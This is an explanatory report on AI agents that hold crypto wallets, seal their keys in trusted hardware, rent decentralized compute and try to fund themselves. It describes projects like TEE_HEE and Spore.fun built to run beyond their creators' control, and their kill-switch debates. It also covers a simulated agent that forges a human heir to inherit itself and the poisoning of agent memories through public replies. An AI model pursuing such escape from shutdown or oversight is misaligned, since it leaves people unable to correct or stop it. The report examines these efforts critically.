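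### Payments that went in circles

Ling and colleagues asked whether the money ever reached anyone independent of the payer. They traced each wallet's funds back to their source and onward from the recipient, and grouped wallets that appeared to belong together.

They classed 21% of the payments on Base as fictitious, because a wallet had paid itself or the money had never left a closed group. Three wallets made nearly all of the self-payments, about 27 million, in November 2025, and all three stopped within two seconds of each other.

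Another 64% of payments stayed within groups of linked wallets that did send some money outside the group. In the largest such group, 337 wallets belonging to an operator called lnpay sent 31.6 million payments to a single address. The payments totaled about $416,000, and 98% of that went back to the wallet that had supplied the money. This cost the operator less than $7,000.

Making many payments was cheap because facilitators paid the network fees. Operators also had a reason to do it, since public rankings list services by their number of payments and some tokens are promoted on the same figures. On 1 January 2026 the largest facilitator began charging for each payment, and traffic began its longest steep fall. Some operators were winding down their wallets in the same weeks, so the fee may not have been the only cause.

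Linked wallets do not prove that the traffic was fake, because a company might fund hundreds of customers' wallets from one account while those customers make real purchases. Ling and colleagues therefore give only a range for independent trade on Base. The lower limit is $187,861, the amount that apparently unconnected payers sent to services in Coinbase's public catalog. The upper limit is $20.3 million, the amount that could not be shown to be circular. The range is too wide to show the true size of the market, but even the upper limit is only about $72,000 a day.

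### What agents buy, and from whom

According to FintecDaily, the largest category of purchases that Chainalysis could classify was the use of AI models, and American wallets made 88.1% of those payments. For example, an agent might pay a few cents to ask a better model than its own a hard question. Data and search services came next.

Hodge found that the mix of spending changed quickly. In late 2025, much of the money was spent on minting joke tokens, which is closer to gambling than to buying supplies. In the first half of 2026, most of the money went to a single payment contract. Spending on AI services recovered in the middle of the year, through an intermediary that routes agents' payments to sellers.

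Few sellers earn much. In June 2026 the catalog listed 25,163 items for sale on Base, but Ling and colleagues traced them to 811 recipient addresses. Only 249 of those addresses had ever received $10 or more. Two operators had posted over three-quarters of the listings and earned about $2,234 between them. When the researchers contacted the 910 websites behind the catalog, only 474 replied with a request for payment. The ledger does not show whether a seller is an AI agent or an ordinary company, so nobody has a good count of what agents sell.

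Customers of the cataloged services mostly bought at certain hours of the day, while the linked wallets paid at a nearly constant rate around the clock. This timing hints that people wanted the real purchases, though some of the buyers may well be agents working on tasks that people gave them during the day.

### Who supplies the spending money

Grigera Naón describes the usual arrangement as one in which a developer puts USDC into the agent's wallet as an allowance, and the agent spends it without asking about each purchase. Several large companies now sell products for this, and in each product the agent spends on behalf of a customer the company can identify.

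Two Coinbase products, Agentic Wallets and Coinbase for Agents, tie the agent to a Coinbase customer. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, made a payment service for agents generally available in August 2026. EconoTimes' *AWS Adds Agent Spending Caps* (2026) reports that the service now has controls on how much an agent may spend and for how long. The agent runs under the AWS account of a customer who pays the bills. The wallet that OpenAI introduced for ChatGPT in November 2026 uses cards instead of crypto, and a bank has to know who its cardholders are.

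So a known person or company stays in charge of each account. That customer can lower the limit or stop adding money, and the provider can close the account.

x402 does not require any of these products. A developer can generate a private key, fund the address and run the agent with software of their own, and the seller sees only an address. Hodge points out that the public registries of agents rely on voluntary claims of ownership that nobody verifies, and that most agents have not registered. It may be impossible for a seller to find out who is behind such a wallet, but somebody still put the money in and has the key.

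Daodu (2026), in *AI Agents Can Already Pay in Crypto*, reports that Amazon and JPMorgan are blocking agents that could pay them, and asks whether identity checks would persuade the companies to accept them. If sellers insist on knowing whom an agent works for, the agent gains little from being able to pay without an identity.

### Crypto or a card?

The best argument for crypto is that the payments are so small. OpenZeppelin puts the minimum fee on a card payment at about 30 cents, 15 times the price of a 2-cent forecast. Estimates by Ling and colleagues imply a network fee of 0.1 to 0.26 cents per payment on Base. Visa itself accepts that payments well under a dollar strain the card system, though it thinks cards suit agents that shop for consumers. The payments have also been getting smaller. Cryptopolitan, a trade newsletter, calculated that they averaged just under 4 cents in one week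 of August 2026.

Allen and colleagues explain that earlier attempts at tiny online payments failed partly because people found it tiring to decide whether each article was worth a few cents, and that cheaper cryptocurrency payments did not help with this. An agent can make hundreds of such decisions a minute within a budget that a person has set.

Software can also hold crypto without a bank account in anyone's name. This matters most for an agent that nobody wants to sponsor, and less for customers of Coinbase or AWS, who already have accounts in their own names.

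However, sellers can avoid a card fee on every sale without a blockchain by selling credit in advance. Suppose the agent's operator pays the forecasting company $10 by card, and the company deducts 2 cents for each of 500 forecasts. A card fee of 30 cents plus 3% would come to 60 cents. Five hundred separate payments on Base would cost between about 50 cents and $1.30 in network fees, whoever pays them, so crypto has no clear price advantage for a regular customer.

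For an agent that buys one item from each of 500 sellers, however, x402 would clearly be cheaper and simpler than keeping 500 prepaid accounts, most of them with money left over. But few wallets use x402 this way so far. On Solana, Ling and colleagues found that 95% of payers sent at least nine-tenths of their payments to a single recipient, though much of that traffic may not be real trade.

Allen and colleagues think crypto is promising for agents because its fees are low and the account holder doesn't have to be human. But they conclude that the industry has shown only that such payments work, and doesn't yet have numbers showing that they work better than centralized alternatives. The number of payments isn't enough to show this. A useful comparison would put the same purchases through both systems and add up the fees, fraud, refunds and cost of turning dollars into stablecoins.

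## Can an AI agent hold keys that no person can take?

With the wallets described so far, an operator or a group of signers could spend an agent's money without the agent's involvement. Some developers have tried to prevent this with a trusted execution environment (TEE). This is an isolated part of a processor that encrypts a program's memory, so that even the machine's owner should be unable to read it or alter the program. An agent inside a TEE can create a private key and sign with it without revealing it to anyone. But in the two best-documented experiments, people could still switch the agent off, and researchers have since broken TEE protections.

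### From launch to first signature

Suppose a developer launches an agent that collects donations and makes small grants, and wants donors to know that she can't take the money. She publishes the source code, packages the program as an image (a file with everything it needs to run) and starts it on a server with a TEE. The processor first calculates the image's hash, a short fingerprint that would change if anyone altered a single character.

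Once running, the program generates a random private key inside the sealed memory and calculates the matching address. It then requests an attestation from the processor, which is a signed statement of which code is running. Its main parts, according to Nous Research's *setting your pet rock free*, are the image's hash, the state of the hardware, a chain of signatures leading back to the chip maker, and a field that the program fills in. The grant agent puts its new address in that field.

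A donor can build the image from the published code and compare its hash with the one in the attestation. If the hashes match and the signatures are valid, a genuine processor was running that code when it reported the address. She or someone she trusts also has to read the code to check that it never outputs the key.

When the agent makes its first grant, the software signs the payment inside the TEE. The server's owner can see the transaction, like everyone else, but not the key.

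Allen and colleagues distinguish integrity (a program runs as written), confidentiality (outsiders cannot see its secrets) and availability (it keeps running). A trusted execution environment (TEE) offers integrity and the confidentiality that most blockchains lack, but not availability.

### What the seal leaves open

The developer will probably want to fix bugs, and a corrected program has a different hash. If the key exists only in the old program's memory, the money is lost when that program stops. Developers can avoid this with a key management service, which also runs in a TEE and gives the key to any version approved under its rules. A developer interviewed for *Trustless Autonomy* (Hu, Liu and Rong, 2025) explained that one person's key, a multisig or a DAO vote can control those approvals. Whoever controls them can approve a version that sends them all the money, so donors need to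 check the rules for updates as well as the current code.

The key management service can also have bugs. zkSecurity's *Audit of dstack* examined an open-source framework for running programs in TEEs and found that some code could leak secrets under the default service. The auditors recommended a separate review of that service.

The host can still switch off the machine, even if the agent has plenty of money for rent, as *Self-Sovereign Agent* points out.

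The language model may also run outside the seal. If the agent sends its questions to a model company, that company could change the answers and so influence the payments without seeing the key. Some of Nvidia's graphics processors have TEEs, so a developer can seal the model as well. Attestation can then show which model is running, but not whether it makes good decisions, and a stranger's message can still mislead a sealed model.

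Finally, donors have to trust the chip maker, because the check depends on its signature. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by an employee of the blockchain company Ritual, argues that Intel and AMD almost certainly keep the root keys for their processors and that a government could demand them. The author admits this is speculative. There is better evidence that outsiders can defeat the seal without the chip makers' help.

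### Attacks on the hardware

In September and October 2025, researchers published two attacks, WireTap and TEE.fail, that work for anyone with physical access to a server and about $1,000 of equipment. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) report extracting attestation-signing keys from fully updated Intel machines. With such a key, an attacker can produce a valid attestation for a program running outside a TEE. The owner of the grant agent's server could show donors a valid attestation while copying the agent's private key. The researchers broke the security guarantees of every application that relied on Intel's TEE through dstack.

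Intel and AMD say that TEEs were never meant to withstand such attacks, and Intel has told the researchers that it cannot fix existing processors with an update. Schneier (2025) objected in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* that physical access is exactly the threat this hardware is supposed to protect against. Who is right depends on where the machine is. A hospital that rents a server from Google can rely on Google's guards to keep strangers away. An agent on a server in somebody's basement needs protection from the server's owner, and Flashbots' *Mind the Gap* explains that an attestation gives no evidence of the server's location. Phala (2025), the company behind dstack, said that its cloud customers were safe but agreed that attestation alone does not prove where a program runs.

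Guards do not help if the cloud company itself is dishonest. Fabricked, an attack that researchers described in 2026, needs no physical access. It lets a malicious host read and change the protected memory of AMD machines and forge their attestations, according to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with Fabricked*. *TDXRay* (2026) describes another software attack, on Intel's TEE, by an operator who controls the host machine. Chip makers can often fix flaws exploited through software, so these attacks may not last as long as the physical ones.

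Chuang and colleagues report that projects have responded by checking that a machine is in an approved data center. This makes theft harder, but it also puts the agent on the premises of a known company that can switch it off. An agent could instead run copies on many independent machines, but then each copy needs the key. If each host has a 1% chance of breaking its seal, independently of the others, the chance that at least one does so is

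1 − 0.99¹⁰ = about 10% with ten hosts, and 1 − 0.99⁵⁰ = about 39% with fifty.

So the copies that protect an agent from being switched off also make its key easier to steal. Splitting the key among the machines, as Buterin considered in 2013, would reduce this risk but make the system slower and more expensive. The Ritual essay's author answered "No, but I believe we can get there" when asked whether a decentralized network of TEEs could be trusted with a billion dollars.

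### An account sealed for a week

The first well-known attempt to seal an agent's accounts came a year before those attacks. Followers of Truth Terminal couldn't check whether Andy Ayrey was writing its posts, because he had the password. Developers from Nous Research, an AI lab, and Flashbots, which works on how Ethereum's blocks are put together, wanted an agent whose independence could be proven. They called it TEE_HEE, and Nous Research dates its release to 29 October 2024.

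The wallet was the easy part, since the program could generate its own private key inside the TEE. The account on X was harder, because the developers already knew its password and could have reset a new one by email or phone. They dealt with this in several steps:

1. The developers gave the program the password to an email account. The program checked that the account had no recovery options and changed the password to one it had generated itself.
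2. It logged in to X through a browser inside the TEE and changed that password too.
3. It linked the X account to the sealed email account, removed any phone number and connected apps, and ended all other sessions.
4. The TEE produced an attestation that contained the account's username. The published code requested this only after the password change, so the attestation was evidence that the developers had lost access.
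5. The program obtained a token that let it post through X's official interface, and it then posted every 30 minutes.

After seven days, the program was to reveal the account's passwords in a log so that the developers could recover the account or pass it to another agent. An observer who trusted the hardware and had checked the code could be fairly sure that no person was logging in to write posts that week. Nous Research called an agent without such an attestation "just a sophisticated puppet".

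TEE_HEE still depended on other people. Its model was outside the TEE, and the developers trusted OpenRouter, a service that passes questions to language models, to return genuine answers. X could have suspended the agent's account. Although the developers had given up control over what the agent posted, they acknowledged that they could unplug the single machine it ran on.

### Spore.fun

TEE_HEE had no business and issued no token. Marvin Tong and a team at Phala launched Spore.fun on 25 December 2024, with rules that required agents to earn their own money and allowed only agents to create new agents. Each agent ran on ElizaOS inside Phala's TEEs, launched a joke token on the Solana blockchain, promoted it on X and was supposed to use the proceeds to pay Phala for computing.

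An agent whose token reached a total value of $500,000 could create child agents with changed settings, such as how often they posted. An agent that did not reach that value within a set time, such as 14 days, was supposed to shut down and send its remaining money to a common treasury. The agents did not fully control their children, because holders of a parent's token could vote on the children's traits, according to *A hybrid marketplace of ideas* (2025).

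*Spore in the Wild* (Hu and Rong, 2025) studied the project from January to April 2025. Hu and Rong collected 17,214 posts by the original agent, about 95% of them replies to other accounts, and traced the agents' tokens on Solana. They also interviewed two of the developers for an hour each. The original agent had two children, Adam and Eve, followed by generations of six, four and one. By 18 May 2025 all 13 descendants were dead. The original agent survived, with $114,072 in its wallet and a token worth $1.1 million in total.

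The breeding rule therefore worked, but no family line lasted more than a few months. Hu and Rong do not say why each agent died, so it is unclear how much was due to the agents' own behavior and how much to a falling market for joke tokens. The target also measured publicity more than income. A token's total value is its latest price multiplied by the number of tokens, so a small purchase at a high price can raise that value by far more than the agent receives.

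Automated traders called snipers caused much of the trouble. The parents' wallets were public, so snipers could see when a parent was about to launch a child's token and buy the cheapest tokens in the same block, leaving few for ordinary buyers. The developers first changed the software to launch seven candidate tokens and keep the one that snipers had affected least, which angered people who had bought the others. A later version launched candidates in stages, dropped any with suspicious trading and published the address only when the buyers looked genuine. Hu and Rong write that snipers wiped out the first generation, but the original agent survived, so they may mean its first attempts to launch tokens for children.

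Other people attacked the agents through their memories. Each agent stored the replies it received and used them in later posts. A developer told Hu and colleagues that people had repeated claims about "Betty's token" until an agent believed it owned the token. The TEE protected the agent's memory from the server's owner, but anyone could add to it by posting on X.

Memory also made identical agents behave differently. Adam and Eve started with the same code, but when a developer proposed letting the community help design their children, Adam rejected the idea and Eve welcomed it. Hu and Rong attribute this to the agents' different conversations and the randomness of language models, not to any intention. Two agents are too few to tell how much each factor contributed.

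The developers kept more power than the project's rules suggested. They rewrote the launch software and built in a kill switch. One developer told Hu and colleagues that the server would stop running an agent if the value of its token fell for two weeks. Hu and Rong write that the developers could also shut down any agent at will. Phala both created the agents and hosted them. X had power over the agents too, because it limits how often accounts can post, requires a phone number from those that use its developer tools and can suspend bots it considers manipulative.

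### Why people build them

For *Trustless Autonomy*, Hu and colleagues interviewed 13 developers, founders and researchers who had worked on such agents, and analyzed ten public talks and panels. The main motive for building them was distrust of people. One interviewee said that AIs "are not going to trick people like humans do". Interviewees also said that an agent with its own keys would not sell off its tokens as a human founder might, and that nobody could secretly change its instructions.

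That last belief is doubtful, since language models can deceive people and be manipulated. But a donor may reasonably fear a founder who can steal the money more than a model that sometimes makes mistakes, especially if the code limits the loss from each mistake. The researchers found their interviewees by contacting known developers and asking for referrals, so the study is good evidence of what builders hope for, but not of whether their customers are safer.

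The builders disagreed about how independent their agents were. One said that his agent ran entirely in a TEE and that its developer could not get into its email or X account. Another pointed out that the models and much of the software connecting them are not on a blockchain. A third said that most agents would stop working if someone cut off their data or access to a model. *Trustless Autonomy* nonetheless describes such agents as having no kill switch by default and as able to run for as long as they can pay. The interviews support this as a design goal but not as a description of most existing agents.

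Whether an agent should have a kill switch was the hardest question for the interviewees. If it has one, donors have to trust whoever controls the switch, and the TEE was supposed to make that trust unnecessary. Without one, nobody may be able to stop an agent that makes harmful decisions. One interviewee suggested human "counselors" who could veto unusual or risky actions, and another suggested a multisig group that could freeze an agent. With either arrangement, the agent could keep its key secret without having sole control of the money. An interviewee whose team kept an agent running said "legally we remain responsible for whatever it does", even though someone else had launched its token.

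### When the owner dies

An agent that pays its own bills may keep running after its owner has died or lost the keys. *Agent Inheritance Protocol*, by Hu and the artist Fangting (August 2026), calls such an agent "feral". Nobody checks whether its behavior is changing or corrects it.

This part of the paper is speculation, since it documents no agent that has outlived its owner. Its real-world example is Spore.fun, whose developers were alive and had a kill switch. The paper also argues that an agent on a blockchain can go bankrupt but never die, because anyone can revive it years later by sending it money. That is true of a smart contract like a Tornado Cash pool, but an agent's model, memory and sealed key are on somebody's server. If the host deletes them, sending money to the wallet will not bring the agent back.

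Suppose a man pays for a year of hosting for a trading agent and dies in January. With today's technology, the agent could keep trading until December without anyone noticing. His children might find an ordinary private key and take over the wallet, but they couldn't if the key existed only inside a trusted execution environment (TEE). A court order wouldn't help them either, unless someone had the power to approve new code.

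The proposed remedy is a fictional Ethereum standard, dated 20 February 2035, that would require every agent to have a human owner and a named heir. When the owner died, the heir could claim the agent. If there was no heir, verified humans would vote on a new owner. A real proposal, ERC-7878, already lets people leave tokens to an heir in this way, but the tokens do nothing until the heir claims them, while an agent would keep making transactions.

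The paper then tests its invention in a contest between attackers and defenders, both played with the help of language models. The attackers first bribed witnesses to declare a living owner dead so they could claim her agents. The defenders added more witnesses and a waiting period in which she could prove she was alive. In the last round, an agent hired people to pass identity checks on its behalf and used them to create a false human heir, through whom it inherited itself.

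These were moves in a game, not experiments with working agents. They do show that such a rule would need reliable proof that someone has died and that an heir is human, which blockchains cannot supply by themselves. Even with both proofs, the standard would bind only developers who chose to adopt it, and a developer who wanted an agent without an owner would have no reason to adopt it.

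## Can an AI agent rent computing power without a person's account?

An agent whose private key nobody can copy still needs a machine to run on. Large cloud companies generally ask for a customer's name and payment card before opening an account, and they can cut an agent off by closing its account. An alternative is a decentralized compute market, where independent owners rent out processors, or sell answers from AI models, for crypto tokens. Some of these markets accept any customer with a private key and enough tokens.

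### Renting a server on Akash

Akash uses its own blockchain to match customers with machine owners, called providers. According to Own Your Mind, a website that scores such projects, neither side has to show identification.

Suppose an agent wants a server with a graphics processor (GPU), the type of chip that runs most AI models. Akash Network's *Deployments & Lifecycle* sets out the steps:

1. The agent writes a file that lists the program to run, the hardware it needs and the highest price it will pay.
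2. It signs a transaction that posts this order on the blockchain and puts at least $5 into escrow, an account that pays out only under the network's rules.
3. Providers bid at or below the maximum price. The order stays open for about five minutes, and bids usually arrive within two.
4. The agent accepts a bid. This creates a lease, which fixes the price and reserves the hardware.
5. The agent sends the details of its program directly to the provider, whose machine typically starts it within a minute.
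6. The provider earns rent from the escrow account for each block, about every six seconds, until someone ends the lease or the money runs out.

At 600 blocks an hour, a bid of 0.2 cents per block comes to $1.20 an hour, so a $5 deposit lasts a little over four hours. When the account is empty, the program stops immediately, and Akash sends no warning. A stopped agent cannot sign an order for another server, so an agent must watch its balance while running or pay for a second copy elsewhere that can restart the first.

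Software can already rent computing power. Javed's *Akash Network*, the network's report on the first quarter of 2026, describes AkashGuard, a hackathon project that checked a set of running services every 30 seconds and asked a language model to diagnose any failure. If the model's confidence was above 70%, AkashGuard closed the failed lease, posted a new order, accepted a bid and waited until the replacement was running. People had built AkashGuard and supplied its money, but nobody had to approve the new lease.

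Since March 2026, Akash customers have paid in ACT, a credit worth about a dollar that they cannot transfer to each other. They get ACT with a credit card or by destroying AKT, Akash's own token. An agent that keeps its savings in a stablecoin and has no card must therefore buy AKT and destroy it before it can pay.

Token holders bear the price risk. Suppose the agent destroys 200 AKT worth 50 cents each and receives $100 of credit, which it spends on rent. If AKT has fallen to 40 cents when the provider cashes in the credit, the network creates 250 AKT to pay the provider, 50 more than the agent destroyed. If the price has risen to 80 cents, it creates only 125.

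Akash Network's *Deploy with akt* explains that a customer can either sign transactions with a private key or use an API key (a password that software sends with each request) from an account on the Console, Akash's website. Akash's one-click service for hosting agents, launched in March 2026, uses a Console key. So the most convenient way to put an agent on Akash still involves an account that a company could close.

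### Cheaper per hour

Akash charges less per hour than a large cloud company. DEXTools' *What Is Akash Network?* (2026) lists an H100, a powerful Nvidia GPU, at $1.20 to $1.80 an hour on Akash and $4.50 to $5.50 on Amazon's AWS, a saving of 60–78%. These prices are only a rough guide, because DEXTools is a crypto trading site and its article is strongly favorable to Akash. Akash Network claims savings of 70–85%, but compared with SageMaker, an AWS service that includes tools for managing AI models as well as the hardware. Theta, a competing network, advertised savings of 50–70%.

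Allen and colleagues recommend comparing what a customer pays for a finished result, such as a given amount of text from a model, because the price of a GPU-hour can be misleading. Machines on these networks usually communicate over the public internet, which is much slower than the cables inside a data center. Suppose a job takes 100 hours on linked machines at $5 an hour, or 400 hours on scattered machines at $1.50 an hour. The job would cost $600 on the scattered machines, $100 more than on the linked ones.

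The difference matters most for training large models, where many GPUs have to exchange data constantly. Running a finished model needs far fewer machines, and the survey describes document review and other work without tight deadlines as a promising use for these networks. That would suit many agents. But the survey found that the industry had mostly shown that decentralized AI is feasible and had not rigorously compared its total cost with that of centralized services, so nobody has shown how much an agent would save by moving to Akash.

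### How much computing is there?

Published figures for Akash's size differ widely.

| Source | Period | Providers | GPUs | Share of GPUs in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Akash Network | 2025 | Not given | More than 1,000 | 60% |
| DEXTools | 2026 | "Hundreds" | Not given | Above 80% |
| TokenPost, from Messari's data | First quarter of 2026 | 58 | 334 | 33.7% |

The last row is the most credible because Messari, a crypto research company, reported figures that were unflattering to Akash. TokenPost's *Akash Activates Burn-Mint Model to Link Compute Demand With AKT Value* summarizes Messari's report. Even so, the row's figures are slightly inconsistent, since customers used an average of 84 GPUs, which is 25% of 334. The summary also says that GPU capacity fell by 57.5% in one quarter, which implies that it started at about 790. Akash may therefore have had more than 1,000 GPUs in 2025 and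 lost most of them.

Customers paid $253,250 in rent that quarter, 45% less than in the previous quarter. Wu puts rent in the first quarter of 2025 at about $1 million and attributes part of the later decline to the falling price of AKT. The number of new leases rose by 27%, so customers were probably renting smaller machines. Akash's own quarterly report highlighted $5 million of spending on computing, which was the total since the network began and included about a twentieth from that quarter.

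A limited supply of computing power could become a problem for an agent before identity checks do. An agent that needs one ordinary server can probably find a provider, but one that needs dozens of GPUs at once would compete for a small supply. In November 2026, Akash announced a market where customers can fix the price of GPU time a month or more ahead. This would help an agent plan its spending, but only "certified participants" can join the pilot in early 2027, according to *Akash launches forward market for future GPU capacity* (Bacudo, 2026). Wider access should follow in the second quarter.

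Other networks' claims also need checking. Wu found that io.net listed 327,000 registered computing devices, of which about 2,000 to 7,000 were active on a typical day. The list included machines that had left the network and fake ones registered during a 2024 attack. Wu adds that no independent body monitors the gap between claimed and actual capacity.

### Buying answers instead of machines

Renting enough hardware for a large model is expensive. Allen and colleagues note that DeepSeek-R1, an open model with 671 billion parameters, can run on 16 H100s. At DEXTools' prices for Akash, those would cost about $460 to $690 a day, even if the agent asked only one question. Most agents do better to run their own software on a small server and pay someone else for each answer. Sellers usually charge by the amount of text, which they count in word fragments. (The industry calls these fragments tokens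 too, but they have nothing to do with crypto.)

Bittensor is a blockchain with markets for many kinds of digital work, including renting out computing power. Each market, called a subnet, has miners, who do the work, and validators, who test and score it. (Validators who maintain a blockchain have a different job.) The network combines the scores, giving more weight to validators backed by more tokens, and creates new tokens as rewards. If a subnet has 1,000 tokens a day for two miners, and one's combined score is three times the other's, they receive 750 and 250 tokens, even on a day when no customer buys anything.

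Chutes is the leading subnet, and its miners run AI models for customers. According to Wu, it pays them 20 to 40 times as much in token rewards as it earns from customers. If customers had to cover those rewards, an answer that now costs 1 cent would cost 20 to 40 cents. The true cost is probably lower, because some of the reward is profit that miners would give up if they had to. Still, a low price on Chutes depends on how much buyers will pay for Bittensor's token as well as on the cost of computing.

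The subsidy is shrinking. In December 2025 a scheduled change halved the new tokens Bittensor creates each day, from 7,200 to 3,600. The ratio of rewards to revenue would also have halved if the token's price and customers' spending had stayed the same. Wu compares the rewards to the losses that Amazon, Microsoft and Google accepted when their cloud services were new, and notes that Bittensor as a whole had revenue of $43 million in the first quarter of 2026. That is about 170 times Akash's rent. But an agent that budgets around a subsidized price has to be ready for that price to rise.

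Venice, a company founded by the crypto entrepreneur Erik Voorhees, sells access to AI models. It introduced a token, VVV, in January 2025. Its instructions for agents from that year describe how software can obtain an API key by locking up VVV and signing a message with its wallet's private key, so no person has to fill in a form. In August 2025 Venice added another token, DIEM, and each DIEM that a customer locks up pays for a dollar's worth of model use every day. An agent can rely on this only as long as Venice honors the arrangement, because Venice, unlike a smart contract, can change its terms or refuse a customer.

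Other sellers take crypto too. *Self-Sovereign Agent* lists AI/ML API and OpenRouter, the intermediary that TEE_HEE used to reach its model. Sellers that take crypto don't necessarily accept anonymous customers, because they can still require an account. Sellers that use x402 can do without one.

### Which models an agent can buy

Independent providers can run only open-weight models, whose developers publish the numbers that make up the model so anyone with enough hardware can run it. AkashML, which sells answers from models running on Akash, offers versions of Llama, Qwen and GLM. In late 2026 the best open-weight models were some months behind the best closed ones from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. An agent that buys from these markets is therefore somewhat less capable than one with an account at a leading company, and may lose work to agents with such accounts.

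A reseller can offer closed models too, but their developers still run them and can cut the reseller off. With an open-weight model, an agent can switch providers and keep using the same model. The networks may eventually make their own models. Wu reports that more than 70 independent operators on Bittensor jointly trained Covenant-72B, which performed as well on standard tests as open-weight models already in commercial use. It has 72 billion parameters, about a ninth as many as DeepSeek-R1.

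These markets handle only a small share of demand. AkashML processed 1.7 billion word fragments a day through OpenRouter in early 2026, and AMBCrypto's *Akash AI model fuels AKT's 17% rally* later reported a record of about 6.5 billion. Even that record was less than 0.03% of OpenRouter's total, which *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) puts at roughly 25 trillion a day.

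### Did the seller run the right model?

A dishonest provider can charge for a large model and run a smaller, cheaper one. The answers might look plausible, and an agent with no person watching could take a long time to notice that its work had become worse.

With an open-weight model, a buyer can send some of the same questions to another provider and compare the answers. If the seller cheats on one answer in ten and the buyer rechecks 20 at random, the chance of testing at least one false answer is

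1 − 0.9²⁰ = about 88%.

Rechecking 5% of all questions adds about 5% to the bill, but comparing the answers is difficult because models choose their words partly at random. Even when the buyer makes the random choices identical in both runs, two machines that run the model correctly can produce different answers. GPUs round numbers as they add them, and different machines may add them in a different order. Suppose a machine keeps only four digits. Adding 0.4 to 1,000 gives 1,000 after rounding, and adding another 0.4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and the total then rounds to 1,001. In a long calculation, such differences can change a word in the answer.

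Some systems rerun the work only after a complaint. The provider puts down a deposit and publishes a result, which anyone can challenge for a limited time. A smart contract cannot repeat the whole calculation, so it compares the two sides' records at the halfway point. If the records match there, the error comes later; otherwise, it comes earlier. Each round halves the search, so about 20 rounds can find one disputed step among a million. The contract checks that step and penalizes whoever was wrong. This costs little when nobody complains, but the buyer has to wait for the deadline to pass, and somebody has to pay for a second run to find an error in the first place. Allen and colleagues describe two ways of handling rounding. The Verde system makes every machine add in the same order, while another system, TAO (no relation to Bittensor's token), accepts small differences within measured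 limits.

A provider can also supply a cryptographic proof that a particular model produced the answer. The buyer can check the proof quickly without repeating the work or trusting the provider, but making it takes orders of magnitude longer than producing the answer. If an answer takes two seconds and the proof takes 1,000 times as long, the agent waits more than half an hour. Most proof systems also simplify the model's arithmetic, so the proven answer can differ from the ordinary model's.

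A newer method checks only a small, random part of the calculation. The provider first commits to a complete record of the run, and the buyer then picks a path through the model and asks for the numbers along it. The check adds only milliseconds and is good at catching a provider who has substituted a cheaper model, but researchers have not yet shown that it catches one who fabricates the record.

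The most practical check today is attestation from a trusted execution environment (TEE), which adds little computation. Akash introduced this option in 2026, and a customer requests it with one line in the order, according to Simplify's *Akash Network*. Only providers with suitable hardware can then bid, so the customer may also pay more because fewer providers compete.

In November 2026, attacks on two sellers of such sealed services showed how much the method depends on correct use. Phala had left a server in a developer mode that bypassed the protection. At NEAR AI, an attacker exploited flaws in the sealed machines' software to run malicious code inside them. The hardware had worked as designed, and an attestation would have correctly identified the flawed software. Miller notes that apart from one audit in 2025, no professional had examined the software these services rely on. Volunteers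 had flagged part of NEAR AI's problem months earlier but missed the steps the attacker used.

None of these methods shows that a provider is reliable, either. According to a 2026 proposal carried by Polkachu, which publishes news for Akash's members, customers have "no trustworthy, on-chain signal for provider quality or authenticity". Customers can limit their orders to providers that an auditor has vouched for, but then they have to trust the auditor.

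### Who can still cut the agent off

Several groups of people could interrupt an agent on Akash. Its provider can end the lease, though the agent gets its unspent money back and can accept another bid. Most providers have been data center operators, who answer to landlords, power companies and local police. Akash is trying to add supply by letting people rent out GPUs from home. Overclock Labs, the company that founded Akash and built AkashML, is registered in Delaware, so American courts and regulators can reach it. They could probably get a customer removed from a service the company runs, but not easily from a server that someone in another country rents out through the blockchain.

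An agent also needs the blockchain to be working when its rent is due. On 2 July 2024, a thief took about 32,000 of Bittensor's TAO tokens, worth some $8 million, from people who had installed a tampered version of its software. The Opentensor Foundation, which ran the machines that maintained the blockchain, put the blockchain into a "safe mode" in which it kept adding blocks but allowed no transactions. This limited the theft but also stopped everyone else's payments, so an agent that had to buy TAO or pay with it that day could not have done so, however much it owned. In March 2025, a flood of spam transactions caused a smaller, temporary disruption to Akash's network.

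The clearest recent case involved OpenRouter, a gateway that supplied most of Phala's traffic, 40 to 75 billion word fragments a day. A security researcher planted fake secrets in questions to AI providers and found that someone had used them. OpenRouter then disconnected three providers, apparently including Phala, and from 11 November 2026 Phala received nothing through it. Phala's machines could still run, but one company had removed most of its customers. Agents that bought through OpenRouter could be moved to other providers, but an agent that OpenRouter itself rejected would have to find another seller.

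A gateway may also be able to read what passes through it. In the same month, a researcher reported that a flaw in Venice's "end-to-end encryption" let Venice, or anyone who broke into its servers, obtain the model's answers. Four volunteer reviews since March, including one by Miller, had missed the flaw. An agent that discussed its trades with a model through Venice would be revealing them to the company, even though it had paid for secrecy.

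Finally, the members of a network can change its rules. In autumn 2026 Akash's token holders voted to abandon their blockchain and move to Solana (Daodu, *Akash Network Is Moving Its AI Cloud From Its Own Blockchain*, 2026). Basis Desk's *Akash Network Approves 24-Month Migration to Solana* (2026) reports that the vote was 97% in favor and that holders will exchange their tokens one for one over two years. A person can follow the instructions for the move, but an agent without an operator would have to learn of it, exchange its tokens and rewrite the software that orders its servers. It would already have faced a similar task in March 2026, when Akash stopped taking rent in stablecoins.

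## Can an AI agent earn enough to keep itself running?

An agent that can rent a server without a person's account still has to pay for it. In 2026 several developers launched agents meant to cover their own costs. The one with the most complete public financial records earned about 2% of what it spent. However, running costs are now low enough that a few steady customers could support a modest agent.

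### The break-even sum

*Self-Sovereign Agent*, an April 2026 paper by Wenjie Qu and three colleagues, defines a self-sovereign agent as an AI system that obtains and spends its own resources to keep itself running, and that plans and acts online without continuing human involvement. The paper describes four levels of progress toward such an agent.

| Level | What the agent can do | What can still stop it |
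|---|---|---|
| 1. Tool-assisted | Carry out long tasks, using accounts and computing that a sponsor provides | The sponsor ends the program or cancels its access |
| 2. Self-funding | Hold money and earn enough to cover its costs | The host shuts down its server, however much money it has |
| 3. Replicating | Set up copies with other hosts faster than people can remove them | New platform rules or market conditions make its methods useless |
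| 4. Fully self-sovereign | Test and install changes to its own strategies, tools and code | No single person or company |

An agent reaches level 2 when it breaks even over some period, such as a week:

expected revenue ≥ model use + tools + hosting + transaction fees + failed attempts.

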